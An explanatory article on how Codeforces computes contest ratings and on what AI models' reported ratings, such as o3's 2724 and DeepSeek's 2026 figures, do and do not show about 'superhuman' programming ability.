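# Top programming-contest ratings as evidence of superhuman ability

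## How does a programming contest turn results into a rating?

In competitive programming, people have a limited time to write short programs that solve algorithmic problems. Each problem sets a precise task, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and limits the running time and memory a program may use. A solution counts only if it gives correct output within those limits on every test the organisers have prepared. Mike Mirzayanov and a group of fellow programmers launched Codeforces, one of the most popular contest sites, in 2009. The site holds a contest, called a round, about once a week.

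After each round, Codeforces updates every competitor's *rating*, a number that summarises their past contest results. The difference between two competitors' ratings predicts who will place higher. Beginners are rated below 1200, and only a couple of people have ever passed 4000. AI developers now quote ratings on this scale for their models. Some of these ratings are higher than nearly every human's, and the models have been called "superhuman". How well the ratings support that description depends on how Codeforces calculates them.

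### What happens in a round

Under the default rules MikeMirzayanov posted for the site, a round lasts two hours and has five problems, though organisers may change both. Contestants all see the problems at the same time and work alone. They may use books, personal notes and the internet, but may not discuss the problems with other people. Since 2024, they also may not ask an AI system to solve a problem.

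During the round, the judging system runs each submission on a small set of hidden tests, called pretests, and immediately reports whether it passed or which test it failed. The system runs the full set of tests only after the round ends. A program that passed every pretest can still fail one of these tests, in which case it earns no points.

Speed matters as well as correctness. A 2024 guide by the user djm03178 gives the scoring formula. In a two-hour round, a problem that starts at 1000 points loses 4 points a minute, and each failed attempt takes off another 50. Someone who solves it at minute 30 after one failed attempt therefore gets 1000 − 120 − 50 = 830 points. The score for a solved problem never falls below 30% of its starting value. Competitors can also "hack" one another by reading a rival's program and submitting an input meant to break it. They gain 100 points if the hack works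 and lose 50 if it doesn't. The easier rounds use a simpler scheme borrowed from the ICPC, the main university team contest. It ranks competitors by the number of problems they solve and breaks ties by the smaller time penalty, adding ten minutes for each failed attempt on a problem later solved.

Codeforces uses these points only to rank competitors, and the rating depends on their places alone. This discards information about how close the scores were. A user pointed out that in one 2017 round, little more than 100 points separated 200th place from 400th. Two failed attempts deducted 100 points, so they could move a competitor down nearly 200 places.

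Codeforces groups its rounds into *divisions* by the difficulty of the problems and the ratings of those who may enter for rating. Division 1 is the hardest and requires a rating of at least 1900. Division 2 is for people rated below 2100, Division 3 for those below 1600 and Division 4 for those below 1400. Some rounds combine Divisions 1 and 2. Stronger competitors can usually enter an easier round "out of competition", as the Codeforces FAQ calls it, without changing their ratings.

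Each rating band has a title, and many of the titles come from chess. A newbie has a rating below 1200, an expert at least 1600, a grandmaster at least 2400 and a legendary grandmaster at least 3000. When Codeforces created the legendary grandmaster title in October 2015, the minimum was 2900, and 4 of about 23,000 active competitors had reached it. In 2024 Gennady Korotkevich, who competes as tourist, became the first person to reach 4000, and MikeMirzayanov added a new rank to mark the achievement.

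### From a gap in ratings to an expected place

The arithmetic comes from chess too. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised a rating system in which the gap between two players fixes the odds between them. Codeforces uses the same rule, the *Elo formula*, for the chance that competitor A places above competitor B:

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is 0, the power of ten is 1, and A's chance is 1/2. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25 and the power of ten is 0.562, so A's chance is 1/1.562, or 64%. At 400 points ahead, the chance is 1/1.1, or 91%. Each 400 points of lead multiplies A's odds by ten, so a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1.

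Competitors in a programming round don't play each other directly as chess players do, so Codeforces treats the final standings as a set of two-person comparisons, in which each competitor counts as beating everyone who finishes lower. Before updating the ratings, it calculates each competitor's *expected place*, also called the seed, by adding up each rival's chance of placing higher, then adding 1 because places start at 1.

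Take a field of four people with ratings of 2400, 2400, 2300 and 2000.

| Competitor | Rating | Chances that each rival places higher | Expected place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2400 | 0.50 (B), 0.36 (C), 0.09 (D) | 1.95 |
| B | 2400 | 0.50 (A), 0.36 (C), 0.09 (D) | 1.95 |
| C | 2300 | 0.64 (A), 0.64 (B), 0.15 (D) | 2.43 |
| D | 2000 | 0.91 (A), 0.91 (B), 0.85 (C) | 3.67 |

The four expected places add up to 10, as they must, since the actual places 1, 2, 3 and 4 do too.

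A contestant's expected place can differ from their position in a list sorted by rating. Replies to MikeMirzayanov's 2010 post, which first described the system, explain why. Suppose one person is rated 3000 and everyone else 2999. That person tops the list but has an expected place near the middle of the field, because each rival has an almost even chance of doing better. If the system used list position as the expected place, the top-rated person could lose rating but never gain any.

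MikeMirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System [updated on October 2015]* gives real figures from before Codeforces Round 318. Korotkevich was rated 3503 and had an expected place of about 1.7. Petr, another of the strongest competitors, was rated 3029 and had an expected place of about 10.7. The Elo formula gives Korotkevich a 94% chance of beating Petr. His expected place is still about 1.7 because many other rivals each had a small chance of finishing ahead of him, and those chances add up to about 0.7.

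### The update after the round

The same 2015 post gives the update rule, which the field of four can illustrate. Suppose A, rated 2400, finishes third.

1. A's expected place was 1.95.
2. A's actual place was 3.
3. Codeforces averages the two. It uses the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which here is √(1.95 × 3) = 2.42.
4. It then searches for the rating at which A's expected place against these same rivals would have been 2.42. The answer is about 2264.
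5. A moves half of the way there, from 2400 to about 2332, a loss of 68 points.

Had A won, the average would have been √(1.95 × 1) = 1.40, the matching rating about 2613, and the gain about 107 points.

The geometric mean is closer to the better of the two places than an ordinary average is, so a very bad finish lowers a rating less. For someone expected to place 2nd who finishes 50th, the geometric mean is 10, while an ordinary average would be 26.

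Finally, Codeforces adjusts the rating changes to prevent inflation. It first shifts everyone's change by the same amount, so that the changes add up to slightly less than zero. It then takes a group of the highest-rated entrants and, if their total rating would still rise, lowers everyone's change again, by at most 10 points. The size of that group is a rule of thumb. In *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, Ebtekar and Liu (2021) call such steps ad hoc heuristics and note that the Codeforces system is not derived from a statistical model. They built a system that is, ran both on the site's history of more than 300,000 rated users and about 1,000 contests, and found that theirs predicted results more accurately. The Codeforces rule therefore works adequately but does not use all the information in the results.

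### How much one round counts

In 2017, the competitor who posts as rng_58 pointed out that under this rule, about 25% of a new rating comes from the latest round and about 75% from everything before it. The expected place comes entirely from the old rating, which reflects all the earlier rounds, so the average in step 3 and the rating that matches it are each about half old results and half new. Step 5 moves the old rating only halfway to that matching rating, so the latest round's share falls from about half to about a quarter.

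We can check this against the example using A's *performance rating*, which measures how well A did in that round alone. A performance rating is the rating at which a competitor's expected place in a contest equals the place they actually took. For A's third place it is about 2090, since someone with that rating would have had an expected place of 3 against B, C and D. That is 310 points below A's rating before the round. The rating fell by 68, which is 22% of that distance and reasonably close to "about a quarter".

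It holds less well for winners. However high a competitor's rating is, every rival has some small chance of placing higher, so the expected place never quite reaches 1, and a first place has no finite performance rating by this definition. The Codeforces update avoids this problem by averaging the 1 with an expected place larger than 1, which always gives a place that some rating can match. Under these steps, a competitor with an expected place of 1.7, as Korotkevich had, would gain roughly 70 points for winning and lose roughly 15 for coming second, a difference of about 85 points before the correction.

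### How much noise a rating keeps

A performance rating reflects both skill and luck. In Ebtekar and Liu's model, each competitor has a skill that changes slowly, and in each round produces a performance somewhere near that skill. The difference between the two is luck in a broad sense, which includes a problem that happens to suit the competitor, a bug that takes twenty minutes to find, or a bad night's sleep. According to one reply to rng_58, someone who solves each problem with probability 50% will solve exactly one out of five in about 15% of contests. That result looks like a collapse, but it happens with no change in skill.

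How much of this luck ends up in the rating? Let *a* be the weight of the latest round, so that

new rating = (1 − a) × old rating + a × performance in the latest round.

Suppose that skill stays constant and that luck in one round is independent of luck in the others. Write V for the variance of a single performance, meaning the average squared distance from the competitor's true level, and W for the variance of the rating. Variances of independent quantities add, and a multiplier enters squared. After many rounds W settles down and is the same before and after an update, so

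W = (1 − a)² W + a² V.

Solving for W gives

W = V × a / (2 − a).

With a = 1/4, the fraction is 0.25/1.75, or 1/7. The plain average of n independent rounds has variance V/n, so a long-standing Codeforces rating is about as precise as the average of seven rounds. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the variance. If one round's performance typically differs from a person's true level by 200 points (a figure chosen only for illustration), the rating typically differs from it by 200/√7, or about 76 points.

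What surprises people, I suspect, would be the number seven, given that many competitors have entered a hundred rounds or more.

Older rounds count less toward the rating. The latest round has a weight of 25%, the one before it 19%, then 14%, 11% and so on, so the last sixteen rounds make up 99% of the rating. The latest round has about the same weight whether it is a contestant's twentieth or hundredth.

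rng_58 complained about this. Glicko, a successor to Elo's system, also stores how uncertain each player's rating is, and ratings move less as that uncertainty shrinks. rng_58 proposed a simpler change for Codeforces, in which experienced competitors would move one fifth of the way in step 5 instead of half. The latest round would then have a weight of about 1/10. By the same formula, the variance would fall to 1/19 of a single round's, making a rating as precise as an average of nineteen rounds instead of seven.

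A smaller weight makes ratings slower to reflect real changes in skill. If a competitor's true level suddenly rises by 200 points, a weight of 1/4 closes about 76% of the gap in five rounds, on average, while a weight of 1/10 closes only 41%. The larger weight may well be better for students who improve quickly, even though it makes everyone's rating noisier.

The figure of seven rests on assumptions that real rounds do not always meet. Competitors can partly choose which results count, because anyone who registers, reads the problems and submits nothing keeps their old rating. Users have long complained that people try a hard problem first and join the standings only if it goes well, which would push ratings up. Ebtekar and Liu note that shorter contests tend to be more variable. They suggest, as one reasonable choice, making the variance of a performance inversely proportional to the contest's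 duration. On that assumption, a performance in a two-hour round has two and a half times the variance of one in a five-hour round.

### Ratings for problems

Codeforces also rates the difficulty of its problems on this scale. A *problem rating* is set so that a competitor with the same rating has an even chance of solving the problem in the contest. The Elo formula gives the chance for other rating gaps, treating the problem as the opponent. In the post that introduced these ratings, Codeforces gives the chance as about 75% for a problem 200 points below the competitor's rating and 90% for one 400 points below. By the same formula, a competitor rated 2400 has about a one in eleven chance of solving a problem rated 2800.

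Problem ratings are rougher than the ratings of people. Codeforces rounds them to the nearest hundred and computes them from results during the contest, when competitors run out of time and skip problems. In 2020 MikeMirzayanov revised the formulas because hard problems in Division 3 rounds had been rated too high. Strong competitors who entered those rounds out of competition often skipped such problems, and the old formulas counted that as failure to solve them. He acknowledged that the new ratings are imperfect too, and users soon pointed out oddities. One problem was rated 3700 although about 130 people had solved it by then. Nobody had solved it during the contest, and another user replied that this was probably because six other problems came before it. A problem's rating therefore reflects the time available and the other problems in the contest, as well as the problem itself. This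 matters for AI models because some methods of rating them start from the problems they solve.

### No fixed zero

Only differences between ratings enter the Elo formula. Adding 500 points to every competitor and every problem would not change any predicted chance. The 400 in the formula is also a convention, which makes a 400-point difference correspond to odds of ten to one. A rating of 3000 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a time of ten seconds over 100 metres. It describes a position relative to a *rating pool*, the set of people whose results against one another fix the scale. If everyone in the pool improved by the same amount before the next round, they would finish in much the same order, and their ratings would hardly change.

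## What could "superhuman" mean on a rating scale?

A rating is a position relative to other people, so a "superhuman" rating has to lie above some group of humans by some margin. People who use the word often specify neither. It could stand for any of at least six claims about an AI system, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Its rating is above a high percentile of competitors, such as the 99.9th.
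2. Its estimated rating is above that of the best current human.
3. It has a better than even chance of placing above that human in a contest.
4. It has a better than even chance of finishing first against a full field of elite competitors.
5. It finishes above every human in nearly every contest.
6. It does better than the best humans could with more time, or as a team.

It's easy to slide from one claim to the next, but none of them follows from the one before it.

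In a pool of 100,000 competitors, a system at the 99.9th percentile still has 100 people ahead of it. Codeforces is close to that size. A user called 123gjweq2 counted 89,352 active users in 2024 and found that a rating of 3000 was at the 99.93rd percentile, so about 60 people had higher ratings. The best competitors are also rated far higher. In spring 2026, Benq led the Codeforces list with 3792. By the Elo formula, someone rated 3000 would place above Benq about 1% of the time.

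Suppose a system's estimated rating is 50 points above Benq's. If its true rating were also 50 points higher, it would have a 57% chance of placing above Benq. But both ratings are estimates, and an estimate has a standard error, the typical distance between it and the value that unlimited data would give. If the standard error of the system's rating is 100 points, its true rating could easily be 50 points below Benq's, and the chance would then be 43%.

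Even a real advantage over Benq doesn't make the system the favourite to win. If it has a 55% chance of placing above Benq, its chance of finishing first is at most 55%, and usually lower because other contestants may beat it too.

A system that wins six contests out of ten is the favourite, but a human still beats it in the other four. To place above one particular rival in 95% of contests, it needs a rating lead of about 510 points. It would need a rating of at least 4300 to do this against Benq, and a higher one to place above whichever human does best on the day. A single win, such as the one reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, could come from a system that wins 60% of contests or one that wins 99%.

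Finally, Codeforces contestants usually work alone for about two hours, so their ratings don't measure what they could do in a week or with colleagues. Mathematics offers an example of the difference. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which eight teams of four or five people had 4.5 hours to solve 23 hard problems. The model o4-mini-medium, then the state of the art on that benchmark, solved 22% of them, while the average team solved 19% and all the teams combined solved about 35%. The combined figure favors the humans, because eight teams tried each problem and the model had only one attempt. Epoch AI also thought people might improve substantially with more time. Models have become much stronger since then, but that doesn't change the gap between the average team and all the teams combined.

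The machine's resources also matter, and a rating alone doesn't show them. The forum post *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle. A human could solve one for about $5.

### Where published definitions draw the line

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed "Levels of AGI", the best-known attempt to define these terms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, but the levels also apply to systems with a single skill. Above "Emerging", the lowest level for AI, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a coding system would be compared with people who can program.

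| Level | Requirement | People who could still be ahead in a pool of 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile | 50,000 |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | 10,000 |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | 1,000 |
| Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | 0 |

These levels cover very uneven ranges of Codeforces ratings. In 123gjweq2's count, a rating of 2400 was at the 99.2nd percentile, so "Exceptional" begins a little below 2400 and extends up to the best human, a range of about 1,400 points in spring 2026. A competitor at the bottom of that range would place above Benq about once in 3,000 contests, and one at the top would do so almost half the time.

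"Outperforms 100% of humans" could also mean outperforming them on average or nearly every time. The examples from Morris and colleagues point toward the stricter meaning. They class Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Exceptional, and the modern chess program Stockfish as Superhuman. *Superhuman isn't well specified* puts Deep Blue's chess rating at about 2850, the best human's at 2837 and the best AI systems' at about 3700. By the Elo formula, Deep Blue would score about 52% against that human, and the modern systems more than 99%. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their classifications are approximate, and researchers don't use the word "superhuman" consistently. Morris and colleagues class the Go program AlphaGo as Exceptional, while *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls it superhuman in its domain, even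 though the two papers share two authors, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg.

*From AGI to ASI* sets a far higher bar for artificial superintelligence. Such a system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It would also have to work perhaps ten times faster. The paper limits the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, which makes human performance "a moving target". Without a limit on tools, humans could in principle match a superintelligence by building one first. Codeforces limits tools more simply, by banning contestants from asking AI systems to solve problems.

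Another approach is to require statistical significance. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to beat groups of human experts in every family of tasks. For each family, the test divides the system's average lead by the standard error of that lead. The threshold might be 2, or roughly 95% confidence. This guards against lucky results, but the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so a system can pass with a small lead if there are enough tasks. If the lead has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, the system needs an average lead of 4 points over 25 tasks but only 0.4 points over 2,500. On a rating scale, a system that passes might have only slightly better than even odds against the best human.

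Definitions of human-level ability tend to use a much lower standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Many people in either group have never written a program. A model could far outperform them in a programming contest and still be rated below the median Codeforces user.

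### What went wrong with language benchmarks

Language researchers had already questioned the term "superhuman". By 2023, AI systems had beaten the human scores on 6 of the 10 tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known test of language understanding. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where those human scores came from in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* and concluded that beating them did not justify calling the systems superhuman.

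On most of the tasks, the humans had answered only a small sample of the questions that the systems answered. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100, about 3% of the test. They got 89% right, and the best of the leading systems got 92.4%. With 100 questions, the human score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the system's lead could easily come from which questions the humans happened to get.

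Other problems put the humans at a disadvantage. One task paid workers an average of $3.60 an hour, which may have reduced their effort. Some of the official answers were wrong. In one case, a passage said that shower gel was an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key said it was bad to wash your hair with it. Benchmark developers often didn't report how many people they had tested or their backgrounds. Declerck and colleagues contrasted these benchmarks with chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the computers' opponents were among the best players in the world. They added that the evidence didn't show humans were still better, either.

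Programming contests avoid most of these faults. Contestants all face the same problems and tests, and many have practised for years and badly want to win. But the conditions can still differ between people and machines, and benchmark developers rarely document them well. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, requires developers who include a human baseline to give the number of participants and their qualifications, because readers can't interpret a comparison with "experts" without knowing what kind of experts they were. Readers also need to know what kind of "competitive programmers" a model was compared with.

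### Compared with which humans?

DeepMind's AlphaCode shows how much the comparison group can matter. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that the system, tested on ten past Codeforces rounds, ranked on average in the top 54.3% of entrants, or at about the 46th percentile. Its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months, or at about the 72nd percentile. Part of the reason for the difference may be that a person who enters all ten rounds counts ten times among the entrants but only once among active users.

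Later papers give lower percentiles for nearly the same rating. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) puts 1258 at the 62nd percentile, and *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark that rates models on Codeforces problems, puts 1261 at about the 64th. The pool of contestants may have changed in the years between, and the percentiles may also be based on different groups of people.

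Even "active user" has no fixed meaning. Jarekczek, another Codeforces user who compiled statistics, counted anyone with a rated contest in the last six months. 123gjweq2 also required at least six contests in total, so that the ratings had time to stabilise. The choice of pool changes a system's percentile even if its ability stays the same. With 100 people ahead of it in the earlier pool of 100,000, the system is at the 99.9th percentile. Adding 100,000 beginners would raise it to the 99.95th, while counting only the 1,000 strongest competitors would lower it to about the 90th.

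GPT-4's ranking on the bar exam shifted in a similar way. It was reported at the 90th percentile, but according to the newsletter One Useful Thing, a reanalysis put it at the 69th percentile of all test takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed.

How much it means to beat every human in a contest depends on who took part. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system finished ahead of all the humans in three Codeforces rounds, and concludes that AI now surpasses the strongest human programmers. Two of the three were Division 2 rounds, which stronger competitors can enter only out of competition. The paper mentions legendary grandmasters among the people its system beat, but the best competitors have no rating to gain in such a round and less reason to enter.

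Beating everyone in a sample is weaker still. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 predicted average opinions about social behaviour more accurately than all 555 participants, which put it in the "100th percentile". But if 0.5% of people were better at this than GPT-4.5, which is 500 people in a population of 100,000, a random sample of 555 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

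The broadest comparison is with everyone who could have become good at programming contests with training. People who take up contests probably have more talent for them than most, so a given rating would likely be at a higher percentile of all programmers than of Codeforces users. The threshold for surpassing the best human might also be higher, though, because the person with the most potential may never have entered a contest, and nobody can measure how good that person would have been.

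### A percentile or the best human?

An AI system's percentile is based on the results of thousands of people, so one person's bad month hardly affects it. It also helps answer practical questions, such as how many people in a given group could do as well as the system. As long as the developer names the group, a percentile is often the more useful number.

Reaching the 99.9th percentile is a poor definition of "superhuman", because 100 humans in a pool of 100,000 would also meet it.

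Requiring a system to beat the best human fits the ordinary meaning of "superhuman", and adding beginners to the pool doesn't make the requirement easier to meet, but this makes the threshold depend on one person. Korotkevich passed 4000 in 2024, but by spring 2026 his rating was 3470 and he was sixth on the Codeforces list. A system rated 3900 would then have been above every human on the list, but below the level he had reached two years earlier. Benq had the highest rating, 3792, and the next highest was 3647. If Benq had left the list, a system rated 3700 would have moved above the best current human with no change in its own performance.

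## How is an AI model given a rating on the human scale?

An AI model can be given a Codeforces rating in three ways. Its developer can enter it in live contests and let the site update its rating. The developer can also simulate contests by having the model attempt past problems, then calculate a rating from the place its score would have taken. The third way is to estimate a rating from which problems the model solved and failed, without using the standings. The same model's rating can differ by hundreds of points depending on the method and its settings.

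### Entering live contests

A model with its own account would be rated the same way as a person. After each round, its rating would move halfway toward the rating that matches the geometric mean of its expected and actual places. This is the most direct comparison, because the model works under the contest's time limit on new problems that it can't have seen in training. It is also slow, because each round closes only about a quarter of the gap between a rating and the competitor's true level. On average, an account that starts 1,000 points too low is still about 240 points short after five rounds and 56 short after ten.

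The main obstacle to rating an AI model in live contests is that contest sites restrict AI use. The Codeforces rule that MikeMirzayanov announced covers everyone in a rated round, including people who enter out of competition. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, also applies its generative-AI rules to unrated participants in its algorithm contests. It has been more open to AI in its heuristic contests, where competitors look for good approximate solutions. A July 2026 update to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* raises the possibility of separate divisions for humans alone and for humans with AI.

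Organisers sometimes make an exception, but the model may still not receive a rating. OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that it had the same ten hours, six problems and limit of 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. Neither score converts to a Codeforces rating. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI use among elite competitors, notes that the IOI has no rating system that adjusts for the strength of the field.

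### Inserting a score into past standings

In a simulated contest, the developer scores the model's submissions, finds the place *m* that this score would have taken, and solves for the rating *r* in

m = 1 + Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Here rᵢ is the rating of human competitor *i*, and the sum is over all the humans in the contest. The right-hand side is the expected place of someone rated *r*. It falls as *r* rises, so a computer can solve for *r* by repeatedly halving the range. This value of *r* is the model's performance rating for that contest, and its overall rating is the average over several contests.

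*CodeElo* uses this method, but its equation leaves out the "1 +". This was harmless for the models of 2024, since it changes the rating of a model in 100th place by only a few points. But it lowers the rating of a model in second place by at least 120 points, because the sum has to equal 2 instead of 1. It also gives a model in first place a finite rating, which the standard definition does not.

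OpenAI used a likelihood instead. Let Pᵢ(r) be the Elo formula's chance that a model rated *r* places above human *i*. For one contest, the log-likelihood is

ln L(r) = Σ ln Pᵢ(r) over the humans the model beat + Σ ln(1 − Pᵢ(r)) over the humans who beat it

OpenAI chooses the single rating that best fits all the contests, averaging within each one so that large contests don't count for more. For one contest, this gives the same answer as the equation above, because the likelihood is highest where the expected number of humans beaten equals the actual number. For several contests, the two methods can give different answers. The pooled estimate stays finite even if the model wins one contest, as long as somebody beats it in another.

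*Solvita* (2026) rates a programming agent in this general way but says that the result is not an official account rating. An official rating also depends on the site's ongoing updates and its rules about who may enter.

### Fitting a rating to solved and failed problems

The third method treats each problem as an opponent. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, used it on a collection of 584 contest problems, for those that have Codeforces ratings. Let πᵢ(r) be the Elo formula's chance that a model rated *r* solves problem *i*, and let yᵢ be 1 if the model solved the problem and 0 if it failed. The estimate is the value of *r* that maximises

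Σ [yᵢ ln πᵢ(r) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − πᵢ(r))] − (r − μ)² / (2σ²)

The sum measures how well a rating explains the results. Without the last term, the best rating would be the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. The last term is a Gaussian prior, a bell curve centred on μ with spread σ, which represents the ratings that seemed plausible before the test.

Unlike a plain success rate, a fitted rating accounts for the difficulty of the problems. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of one group of problems, which gave it a rating of 1923, and 37% of a much harder group, which gave it a rating of 2495.

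The prior matters most when a model solves every problem. Suppose it solves ten, all rated 3000. The sum alone keeps improving as *r* rises, so only the prior keeps the best rating finite. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) uses a prior centred on 3100 with a spread of 500, which would give a rating of about 3580. If the centre were 1500, the same results would give about 3330. With a hundred problems and a mixture of successes and failures, the two priors would typically give ratings only about 30 points apart. Zheng and colleagues don't give the values they used.

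The method's designers describe it as neutral about speed because it doesn't reward a model for typing instantly. They estimate that ignoring typing time, as some developers do, adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating. But the problem ratings come from people working under a time limit. A human who fails the sixth problem may have had only ten minutes left for it, while a model can start it fresh, so the method still gives the model some credit for not being in a contest.

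This method is still used because it doesn't need standings or a contest score. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) uses it to measure models that can look up reference material.

### How OpenAI rated o3 at 2724

OpenAI's February 2025 evaluation of an early version of o3 shows how many choices go into one number. It used 12 contests at Division 1 level, some of them combined with Division 2, held between December 2023 and August 2024. They contained 102 problems, all published after the cut-off date for the model's training data. OpenAI left out one contest because it included an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, and this was inconvenient to grade. The evaluation then went as follows:

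1. o3 produced 1,162 samples, or complete attempts, for each problem.
2. A learned scoring function ranked the samples and chose up to ten to submit.
3. OpenAI ran each submission on the full set of tests and counted the problem as solved if any of the ten passed.
4. For each solved problem, o3 received the median score of the humans who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts.
5. The total score gave o3 a place in each contest, and the likelihood fit turned the 12 places into a rating.

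o3 received a rating of 2724, which placed it at the 99.8th percentile and among the top 200 active competitors. OpenAI checked that the method recovered the known ratings of human contestants. o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, or 72%. OpenAI noted that the very best humans were still much stronger, solving more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

Some of these choices lowered o3's rating. The model could work on every problem at once, and OpenAI says using its real thinking time on a large enough cluster would have given a higher rating. Under the usual scoring for a two-hour round, giving the model a borrowed time of 30 minutes when it needed one minute lowers its score on a 1000-point problem by 116 points. The model was also limited to ten submissions, a limit human contestants don't have.

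Other testing choices also helped o3. Human contestants see only the pretest results during a round, so they may stop working on a program that later fails the full tests. o3 could move on to its next submission after failing any test in the full set. OpenAI argues that this made little difference, because Division 1 pretests are usually thorough. Leaving out the interactive problem may also have helped, since Zheng and colleagues later found that o4-mini-high was weak on interactive problems.

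Choosing among 1,162 samples helped o3 by far the most. OpenAI published the number of correct samples for each problem, so we can estimate what o3 would have solved without that choice. The ratings below come from the third method, without a prior.

| What o3 submits | Problems solved, out of 102 | Fitted rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random sample | 46 | 2115 |
| Ten random samples | 62 | 2530 |
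| The top-ranked sample | 62 | 2530 |
| The ten top-ranked samples | 73 | 2830 |

One submission chosen by the ranking did as well as ten chosen at random. The full procedure rated about 700 points higher than a single random sample. The last figure is higher than OpenAI's 2724, probably in part because this fit ignores time and failed submissions.

The 2724 rating applies to o3 combined with a procedure that generates 1,162 programs for a problem, ranks them and submits the best, and with the computing power this takes. No human contestant works this way, but that doesn't make the rating wrong, since a system can include its selection procedure. Someone who asks o3 for a single answer gets much weaker performance.

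The same issue affects a disagreement about o4-mini. OpenAI gave it a rating of 2719 with tools and several attempts. Zheng and colleagues allowed no tools and found that the rating of its medium setting rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. They suggest that tools, which let a model run and test its code, explain most of the remaining gap of about 400 points. That is plausible, but if OpenAI used a similar procedure for both models, ranking the samples could also explain much of the gap. In the table above, ranking adds about 300 points to the rating achieved with ten random samples.

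### CodeElo made different choices

*CodeElo*, published a month before the o3 evaluation, tested models on 387 problems from 54 contests held from May to November 2024. Each model had eight attempts per problem. *CodeElo* submitted the programs to Codeforces itself, which avoided the risk that homemade tests would accept bad solutions. It cites figures suggesting that about 4% of the programs that pass all the tests in CodeContests, an older public dataset, give wrong answers on Codeforces, and about 42% exceed the time limit.

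CodeElo assumed that models submit within the first minute, so they lost no points for time, only for failed attempts. This is more generous than OpenAI's use of the median human time, but CodeElo had no ranking step to choose among a thousand samples.

It also left out contests that were purely Division 1, because most models at the time couldn't solve even their easiest problems, but kept rounds that combined Divisions 1 and 2. o1-mini, the strongest model tested, was rated 1906 in Division 3 and 1197 in the combined rounds, even though the equation accounts for opponents' ratings and should therefore give similar results in any division. Part of the reason may be that the time a model takes doesn't count against it. In an easy round, many people solve the same number of problems, and the one with the smallest time penalty places highest.

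A CodeElo rating and an OpenAI rating therefore don't measure quite the same thing, even though both are based on Codeforces contests and presented as comparable with human ratings.

### The ratings developers reported in 2026

By 2026, developers were reporting ratings well above o3's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, rates the company's V4-Pro model at 3206 and places that score 23rd among human competitors. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported 3471 for a newer model, one point above Korotkevich's rating in spring 2026, when he was sixth in the world.

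The two reports differ greatly in how much they disclose.

| | o3 | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | 2724 | 3206 | 3471 |
| Contests | 12, Division 1 level | 14, Division 1 | Not stated |
| Problems | 102 | 114 | Not stated |
| Submissions per problem | Up to 10, the best-ranked of 1,162 | Up to 10, drawn at random from 32 | Not stated |
| Tests | Full Codeforces tests | Tests built by experts | Not stated |
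| Score for time | Median human solver | Median human solver | Not stated |

DeepSeek's method for V4-Pro closely follows OpenAI's, except that it draws ten of the 32 samples at random and submits them in random order. The reported rating is the average over all possible draws. V4-Pro therefore reached 3206 without the ranking that had added hundreds of points to o3's rating. If the other conditions were equal, the 482-point gap between the two models would understate the improvement. However, the contests were different, and DeepSeek used its own tests, which would raise the rating if they let some incorrect programs through.

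The amount of thinking also matters. With a shorter limit on its reasoning, the same V4-Pro model rated 2919 instead of 3206.

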